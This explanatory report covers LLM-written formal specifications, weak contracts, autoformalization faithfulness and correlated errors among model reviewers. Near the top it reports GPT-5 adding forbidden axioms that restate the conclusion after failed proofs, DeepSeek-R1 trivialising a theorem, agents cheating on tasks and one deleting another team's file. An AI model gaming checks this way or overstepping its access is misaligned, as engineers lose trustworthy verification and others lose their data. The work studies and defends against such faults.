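|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 34% | 43% | 94% |
| Told to prove "true" | 65% | 66% | 89% |
| Told to prove "false" | 69% | 72% | 90% |
| Told to prove "true", with hint | 65% | 62% | 86% |
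| Told to prove "false", with hint | 69% | 68% | 86% |
| Two steps | 34% | 27% | 71% |

GPT-5 reported failure about as often as it should have according to the official answers, and only slightly less often with the hint. DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly in these one-step conditions. A model that distorted its translations to fit the requested answer would have reported failure much less often. Kim and colleagues concluded that neither model gamed the task systematically.

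Claude Opus 4.5 also reviewed 124 wrong answers from the one-step conditions and judged 95 of the translations faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation should not produce a wrong answer, so many of the 95 must involve ambiguous problems, questionable official answers, or faults that Opus missed. The hint may have had some effect, since Opus judged 17 of 49 translations unfaithful with it and 12 of 75 without it.

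Splitting the work into steps changed the result. In the second step, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs (12%), although its instructions forbade changes. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these additions and found that 59 just stated the conclusion to be proved. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after a failed proof attempt. DeepSeek-R1 changed its axioms only twice, but some of its translations were already wrong after the first step.

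One problem shows both patterns. The premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a further rule connecting Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula and answered "true", even though it had written in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. The reviewing model did not detect the fault.

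The two-step condition may have caused some of this, because it required a complete proof even when none existed. Engineers create the same situation when they give a model a faulty program and a contract that exposes the fault, and ask for the finished proof. The experiment is evidence against routine gaming, but it suggests that a model may add assumptions when a proof fails and one is required. These were short logic puzzles, though, and with a program's contract there are other ways to make a proof easier, such as deleting a postcondition.

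Engineers can guard against changes like GPT-5's by locking the specification before the proof begins and having a simple program reject any run that alters it. These steps would not help with a translation that was too easy to satisfy from the start.

Nobody seems to have published the same test with the models of late 2026. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, provides indirect evidence. It reports that, on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was using. The tasks were not specification writing, so these rates don't measure how often a model would weaken a contract. But differences this large are a reason to test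 each model separately instead of assuming that GPT-5's behaviour is typical.

### Testing contracts against wrong answers

Models also write weak contracts when nothing rewards them for it. Fan and colleagues obtained contracts from English descriptions, and one in eight was too weak. Some newer benchmarks measure this weakness with correct and incorrect examples, much as Lahiri proposed.

*VerusEval* (2026) tests contracts against right and wrong outputs for Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. A sorting contract that demands only increasing order would pass the test with right outputs but fail the one with wrong outputs, since it accepts an empty list for 3, 1, 3. VerusEval adds a third test, of whether the precondition excludes inputs that the routine is not meant to handle. A contract could avoid accepting wrong outputs if its precondition excluded the inputs, so the first two tests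 also require the contract to admit the input. A narrow or vacuous contract therefore loses points too.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) applied tests of this sort to problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that compiled for 527 problems, and the tests rejected 191 of them (36%). Not all of the 191 were too weak. In summarising research on LLM-written Verus specifications, Tolmach and Klaus list three kinds of fault: missing assumptions about the input, acceptance of wrong outputs, and rejection of right ones.

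Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), which used 110 programs in Dafny, a language with built-in contracts. The paper compares the model's contracts with experts' contracts and lists only four (3.6%) with a precondition that was too permissive or a postcondition that was too strong. The tests probably explain much of this result. When Dafny checks a test that calls a routine, it uses the routine's contract and ignores the code inside. For example, a test might sort 3, 1, 3 and assert that the result is 1, 3, 3. If the contract guarantees only increasing order, Dafny can't prove the assertion and reports an error, even though the program sorts correctly. Without the test, Dafny would have accepted the weak contract.

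Opus 4.5 corrected the contracts for all four remaining programs with the help of tests that ought to fail. If Dafny proved one of these tests, the system reported an error to Opus and asked it to try again. Someone has to supply the right and wrong examples, but people find it easier to judge an example than to read a contract.

Specifications that are wrong may be a bigger danger than ones that are too weak. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote contracts for faulty C programs. Some of the contracts accepted the faulty program, and the study found that this happened more often because the program had misled the model than because the contract was too weak. For example, given a sorting routine that drops repeated numbers, a model might write that the result contains each number exactly once, which is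 strict but wrong. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a contract that the tool could read and that was consistent with the requirement. The study could not determine whether many of the more complicated contracts were right, including 42% of the readable ones from GPT-5.5.

If a model writes a specification by describing what the program already does, a faulty program passes, whether or not the model was looking for an easy proof. Engineers could reduce this risk by having the model write the specification from the requirement before it sees any code.

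### False statements that become provable

Mathematics has a similar problem. If the formal version of a problem is wrong, a prover may solve a different problem. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) cites several audits that found missing or added hypotheses in formal versions of mathematical statements that the computer had accepted. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, although only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

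*FaithformBench* (2026), by Cornish and colleagues, gives a clear example. It starts with the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right value is 9 × 5 = 45. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. The hypothesis is impossible, so Lean will accept a proof of the false step. This is another form of vacuous contract, and a prover could detect it by deriving "false" from the hypothesis alone.

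Cornish and colleagues made this into a general test by changing correct steps of reasoning into incorrect ones. A faithful translation of a false step has no proof, so if a prover finds a proof, the translation must have changed the meaning. Their benchmark contains 12,784 steps, each with an altered version, and they tested eight systems, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. All four models trained specifically for translation sometimes turned false steps into provable statements. Those that translated correct steps best made this error most often, so training a model to produce provable statements may make it worse at preserving mistakes.

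Engineers need a formal specification to preserve the mistakes in the original requirements. Suppose one requirement says that the doors open within a second of the driver's command, and another says that they never open on a moving train. The two conflict if the driver gives the command more than a second before the train stops. If the translation is faithful, the proof that the system meets both requirements fails, and someone has to decide which takes priority. If a model adds "if the train is stationary" to the first requirement without flagging it, the change may well be correct, but no person will have made the decision or told the drivers about it.

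### No crash on any input under 64 megabytes

Some properties are hard to weaken because they mean the same thing for every program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest example so far, a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. The project replaced the random data with proofs about all data up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and address whether the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes.

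This specification needs little interpretation. Writing past the end of a block of memory is an error whether the library reads images or web pages, so people can review one definition and reuse it 123 times. Claude also had less room to choose an easy statement, since the tests already existed. The property was not trivial, because some libraries failed it. In those libraries, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and had to patch them before it could complete the proofs.

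The proofs are also about the compiled machine code rather than a model of the program, which avoids a fault that Tolmach and Klaus describe. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a widely used database that relies on a published protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd, so a proof about it would have established little about the real program.

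The results apply only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and to inputs below the size limit. They cover only the ways the fuzz tests call each library, about two per library on average, and another program might call it differently. They also rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a family of processors less common than the x86 processors in most PCs. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar end-to-end proof for a single x86 program, written with AI models and expert guidance. A narrow specification like this does little harm if its limits are stated, because users can check whether their case falls within them.

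The larger limitation is that a program can satisfy the property of never crashing and still be wrong, as a sorting routine does when it returns an empty list. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers such bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

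Past accidents suggest how much such a property would cover. Trying to prove it for all inputs would probably have exposed the conversion that failed on Ariane 5 and the thread that stopped on the Cambrian Coast line, although the October proofs would not have applied to that thread, because it ran alongside others. But Mars Polar Lander's software, MCAS and the Panama planning program ran without crashing. To catch their faults, someone would have had to write a specification about engines, stabilizers or doses, and that specification could have been too weak.

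Keles argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and name the proved properties instead. When researchers announced seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, or CompCert, a verified compiler, readers could assume that the proved properties were not trivial, because the proofs had taken years, the researchers' reputations depended on them, reviewers had examined them, and other teams had built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Reviewers are unlikely to examine many of the new specifications as closely.

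## Whether reviewers and other models catch the errors

If people don't have time to read every specification closely, they can ask other LLMs to read them, or have several LLMs write the same specification and compare the results. Both methods work less well the more often the LLMs make the same mistake. A mistake that defeats several supposedly independent versions or checks at once is called a common-cause error, and engineers have argued since the 1980s about how often such errors occur.

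### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The argument began with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The method works best if separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

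Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they trusted.

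Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight failed. If the failures had been independent, only about 127 inputs would have made two or more programs fail, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were in basic geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from the specification, which they had rewritten after problems in an earlier experiment. But a mistake in the specification would probably have gone unnoticed, because the trusted program solved the same stated problem.

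Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that even mistakes that looked unrelated could make programs fail together, because certain inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the problem. They also thought minor changes in how people develop the software would not help much.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the method, and three of his former students objected that the experiment was a small class exercise without proper development standards, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to their own study at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any the UCLA group had published. The UCLA study had counted faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. A NASA experiment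 with 20 programs from four universities tested this and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. John Kelly, one of the critics, had worked on it. That seems to settle whether failures coincide, although all these experiments used students.

Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been around 3 × 0.0007², or 0.00015%, several hundred times lower than the rate for a single program.

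### Two checkers that each miss a fifth

The same arithmetic applies when people or LLMs review specifications. Suppose there are 100 errors and each of two checkers misses 20. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses a fifth of the 20 errors that the first missed, so four errors remain.

Now suppose that neither checker can detect 15 of the errors, perhaps because both misunderstand "until". Each then misses five of the other 85, or about 6%. The second checker misses about 6% of the five that the first misses, which is 0.3 errors, so 15.3 errors get past both.

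Checkers can also miss the same errors without having a blind spot, because some errors are harder to find. If nobody misses the 50 easiest errors and each checker independently has a 40% chance of missing each of the other 50, each still misses 20 on average. But both miss 16% of the hard ones, or eight on average.

| Situation | Errors missed by both of two checkers | Errors missed by all of three checkers |
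|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 4 | 0.8 |
| 50 errors are easy and 50 are hard | 8 | 3.2 |
| 15 errors are invisible to every checker | 15.3 | 15.0 |

A third checker is worth adding in the first two situations and almost useless in the last.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the anti-missile experiment by giving the original specification to coding agents, which are LLM systems that write and test programs on their own. The underlying models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given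 size, but many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. The two calculations disagree when the points form an obtuse triangle, because a smaller circle can then contain them.

Ron and colleagues also simulated a vote among every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But a single program accounted for 10,469 failures, and without it the average for one program would have been about 173. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from outvoting that program.

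*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly older and smaller models on 224 programming problems. In 66% of pairs of programs, the two failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. This rose to 72% for inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, which is worrying because requirements failures often involve unusual conditions. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

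Reviewing is a different task from programming, but LLMs seem to share errors there too:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more.
- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten LLM judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two.
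- *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of measurements, but did not reduce the blind spot that both models shared.
- *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that LLM reviewers reported. Two reviews by the same model had 52% of their findings in common, and reviews by different models had 37% to 46%.

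At a correlation of 0.21, ten judges carry as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. This follows from the standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation, which gives 10 / 2.89 for ten judges. Hossain and colleagues report the same figure. Adding more judges can't raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

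If missed errors had the same correlation, two checkers that each miss 20 of 100 errors would both miss about seven. A correlation of 0.36 would raise this to about ten. So on average, LLM checkers seem closer to the middle row of the table than to the last one. A second model helps, though much less than it would if the models missed errors independently, and the average could hide kinds of error that every model misses.

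Engineers can learn more from several models by examining every disagreement than by taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote discarded some correct answers. A control system in flight may have to vote because it needs an answer at once, but a project that is still writing its specification can stop and ask someone.

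### Contradictions between formulas

Solvers, programs that decide whether logical formulas can be true together, can check specifications without an LLM's judgement. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, combined one with LLMs small enough for a company to run on its own computers. They tried it on three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The correct formulas are

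always (request → eventually granted)

always (not granted)

eventually request

The solver finds that no system can satisfy all three and identifies the formulas responsible. When Andresel and colleagues reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as always (not request). The solver again found a contradiction, this time between the mistranslation and the third formula, so the check can also expose translation errors.

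But whether the check finds an error depends on the rest of the specification. Without the third requirement, the first two formulas are consistent, because a system that never receives a request satisfies both. Weak formulas are especially likely to pass, since a formula that forbids less is harder to contradict. The faulty override formula, for example, forbids nothing during EMCON or HERO, so even a second formula that required an override at those times would not contradict it. The check therefore mainly finds formulas that are too strict. A prover would often expose those later, but finding them before anyone has written the program saves work.

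LTLGuard can also send a contradiction back to the LLM to resolve. That is reasonable for a mistranslation, but if the requirements themselves conflict, engineers should decide which takes priority. Andresel and colleagues tried the check on only a handful of requirements, so it is unclear how many real errors it would find.

### One requirement in two languages

A solver can also prove that two formulas have the same meaning, so it can be used to compare separate translations of one requirement. But both translations may contain the same error. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications written by Qwen3.6-Flash, eight shared the same error, allowing −1 even when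 such a position exists. Only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen a wrong specification.

Their remedy is to make the model write the specification in two specially built languages:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications in an ordinary formal language.
2. A program cuts the drafts into fragments and turns these into the vocabulary of two small languages. It cuts them differently for each, so that every draft has a different structure in the two languages.
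3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver compares them and accepts a specification only if it has the same meaning as one in the other language.

The idea is that a model is less likely to repeat a mistake if it has to build the formula from different pieces. Dai and colleagues compared this with a vote, and with a round trip in which the model translates a formula into English and back and the solver checks that the meaning has survived. They used GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash, the latter with and without reasoning, on two sets of programming problems. A specification counted as correct if it accepted the right outputs and rejected those of every faulty program they tried. The averages were:

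| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct, easier set | Tasks with an accepted specification | Accepted specifications that were correct, harder set | Tasks with an accepted specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 58% | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Round trip | 55% | 65% | 29% | 52% |
| Two languages | 67% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

The two-language method was right more often but accepted no specification for most tasks. That trade-off is sensible for safety-critical work, because a person can look at the rejected tasks. But a third of the accepted specifications in the easier set and over two-fifths in the harder set were still wrong, so agreement is far from guaranteeing that a specification is correct.

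Using two languages made errors only slightly less alike. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same meaning in 21.9% of cases across the two languages, compared with 25.2% within one ordinary language. In the harder set, the figures were 5.7% and 10.1%. One would expect a modest effect, since the same model reads the same English both times. Knight and Leveson noticed a similar limit in an earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis, where one person wrote specifications in three languages, and called its independence "syntactic only".

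Disagreement between the languages also revealed a question for the user. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but doesn't mention the case where the second word is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications made the answer "false" in that case, and in the other all ten made it "true". Looking at only one language would have suggested that the answer was clear.

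### Translating the contract back into English

Back-translation turns a formal specification into plain language without access to the original requirement, so that someone can compare the two. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use one LLM for the back-translation and another, the judge, for the comparison. In one of their examples, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, and the contract is

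a[0..a.Length − 1] = c

The first model describes this as returning all elements except the last. The judge compares that description with the requirement and reports that the contract removes an element from the wrong end.

Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. Of the formal statements, 362 were Dafny contracts and the rest were mathematical theorems in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Some pairs matched, while others had a requirement or formal statement altered so that they no longer did. All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs still passed verification, as the sorting contract that allows an empty list would. About a third of all the pairs contained statements rewritten without changing their meaning, to keep the judge from simply looking for signs of editing.

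The score is the average of the share of matching pairs that the judge accepts and the share of mismatched pairs that it flags. Guessing gives a score of 50.

| Judge and method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown both texts at once | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
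| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with back-translation | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, shown both texts at once, with the list | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, with back-translation | 95.3 | 95.2 | 96.1 | 92.8 |

Back-translation raised Sonnet's score by 8.2 to 9.8 points over the plain comparison, though about half of that gain came from the list. It made almost no difference for Gemini, the strongest judge, once Gemini had the list. The strongest models of late 2026 may therefore gain little from back-translation. Gemini's prompt also included the formal statement, and including it lowered Sonnet's score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, so full back-translation might have helped Gemini slightly more.

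Most of Sonnet's improvement over the comparison with the list came from fewer false alarms. The share of mismatched pairs that it flagged rose only from 92.3% to 94.5% for Dafny, and fell from 95.9% to 88.4% for Lean. Fewer false alarms save reviewers time and make them more likely to take the remaining alarms seriously. But on a safety-critical project a missed error usually does more harm than a false alarm, and by that standard back-translation made the check for Lean worse.

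The faults were also artificial. Over 80% of the mismatched pairs in Isabelle and Rocq just contained the opposite of the original statement, which is easy to notice. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Mathesis*, that used DeepSeek-V3 on model-written formal statements whose faults people had identified by hand. A round trip scored 0.65 there and a direct comparison scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect. They also cite *Verus-SpecGym*, where an LLM judge missed a quarter of the faulty specifications that tests with example outputs had exposed. Dropping those tests because a judge has approved the contract would be unwise.

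### People who read formulas

Human reviewers make somewhat different mistakes from LLMs, so they are valuable even if they aren't more accurate. But in Greenman's surveys even researchers misread some simple LTL formulas, and misunderstanding "until" is common enough that two reviewers could easily miss the same error, as the specialists who prepared and reviewed Ma's reference formulas apparently did.

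Reviewers find many errors when they read carefully. Amster and colleagues cite researchers who manually reviewed the specifications in a set of verified-programming tasks and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated. Nobody knows how many faulty specifications they missed.

Reviewers seem to catch errors more easily when they check a formula in pieces. The tool nl2spec shows users which part of a sentence became which part of a formula and lets them correct each part. Andresel and colleagues report that on 36 difficult sentences, OpenAI's early Codex model produced the intended formula for 44% by itself and 86% with users' corrections. With GPT-3.5, the share rose only from 33% to 58%. An answer counted as correct only if it matched what an expert had meant, so a reviewer working from someone else's ambiguous requirement may do worse.

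In the claimcheck experiment, the judge flagged 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the mismatched pairs when the model that did the back-translation could read the requirement first, presumably because its description drifted towards what the formula was supposed to mean. Human reviewers' descriptions may well drift in the same way. Projects could have reviewers write down what a formula allows and forbids before they read the requirement, which would take little extra work. They could also give reviewers concrete questions, such as whether the formula permits an override during EMCON.

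### Which checks find which errors

Amster and colleagues left a group of 60 Dafny contracts out of their test. Someone had weakened each of these contracts together with its requirement, so the two often still agreed. A match may be the correct result for claimcheck in such cases, even though the program can do the wrong thing. An omission in a real requirements document has the same effect. If the requirement leaves out what happens when a thread stops, a faithful formula leaves it out too, and more reviewers or better models will not find a difference between the two.

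The entries in this table are judgements based on the accidents and experiments, not measurements:

| Check | Missing requirement | False assumption about equipment | Misjudged user or hazard | Formula that is wrong or too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for contradictions | No | Only if another formula contradicts it | No | Some, mainly if too strict |
| Two translations of one text | No, though they can expose ambiguity | No | No | Yes, unless both contain the same error |
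| Back-translation | No | No | No | Usually, for short contracts |
| Person comparing formula and requirement | Only from outside knowledge | Only from outside knowledge | Only from outside knowledge | Often |
| Independently written requirements | Yes, unless both groups overlook it | If the groups believe different things | If the groups believe different things | No |
| Simulation | If someone simulates the situation | If the simulator does not share the assumption | With ordinary users | If the program misbehaves |
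| Unusual conditions on real hardware | Often | If the test includes the right condition | With ordinary users | If the program misbehaves |
| Monitoring in use | Once the situation occurs | With a second source of information | From what users really do | If the program misbehaves |

Vacuity detection would have the same entries as back-translation in the first three columns, because it too examines only the formal side.

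### Checks that go beyond the document

The closest equivalent to N-version programming for this problem is to have two groups write requirements independently, each starting from what people need and what could hurt them. Knight and Leveson describe an early project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues did this at the next step, formal specification. They compared two independent specifications mathematically and found faults before anyone wrote the software. For the train doors, a group that included a brake engineer would probably have written a rule about sliding wheels, and the comparison would have shown that the other group had none.

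The results with programs suggest that the two groups will leave some of the same gaps, particularly if they have similar training. All the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so distance alone did not prevent them. An LLM could write the second set cheaply, and the experiments in which models looked for missing requirements suggest that it would find some. But if an LLM also wrote the first set, a second model is a poor substitute for people with different experience.

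Simulation can cover thousands of situations at low cost, but its results are only as accurate as the simulator. The simulations for Ariane 5 lacked the actual guidance unit, and those for the 737 MAX lacked the full set of cockpit alarms, both of which were crucial.

Tests on real hardware can reveal facts that nobody on the software team knows. The most useful are off-nominal tests, in which something is broken, late or out of order. Repeating the Mars Polar Lander leg test with correctly wired sensors, for example, would probably have saved the mission.

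Someone still has to think of a test that would expose the error. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several programs fail together. They suggest that people who write tests may make the same mistakes as people who write programs. The same could happen if one LLM drafts both the specification and the test plan. A tester who has worked with the equipment and hasn't read the specification is more likely to try something its writer did not consider.

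Monitoring a system in use can expose errors that got past everything else, though only after people have begun to rely on it. It is most useful for errors that show up in the data before they cause harm, as Mars Climate Orbiter's wrong units might have. Formal domain assumptions make this kind of monitoring easier to set up, since a program can check each one while the system runs. The speed assumption for the train doors is

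always (moving → speed ≠ 0)

A monitor for this formula needs a source of motion data other than the speed signal, such as radar or satellite positioning. If it uses a second wheel sensor instead, locked wheels could make both sensors read zero, and the monitor would report no violation while the train slides with its doors open.
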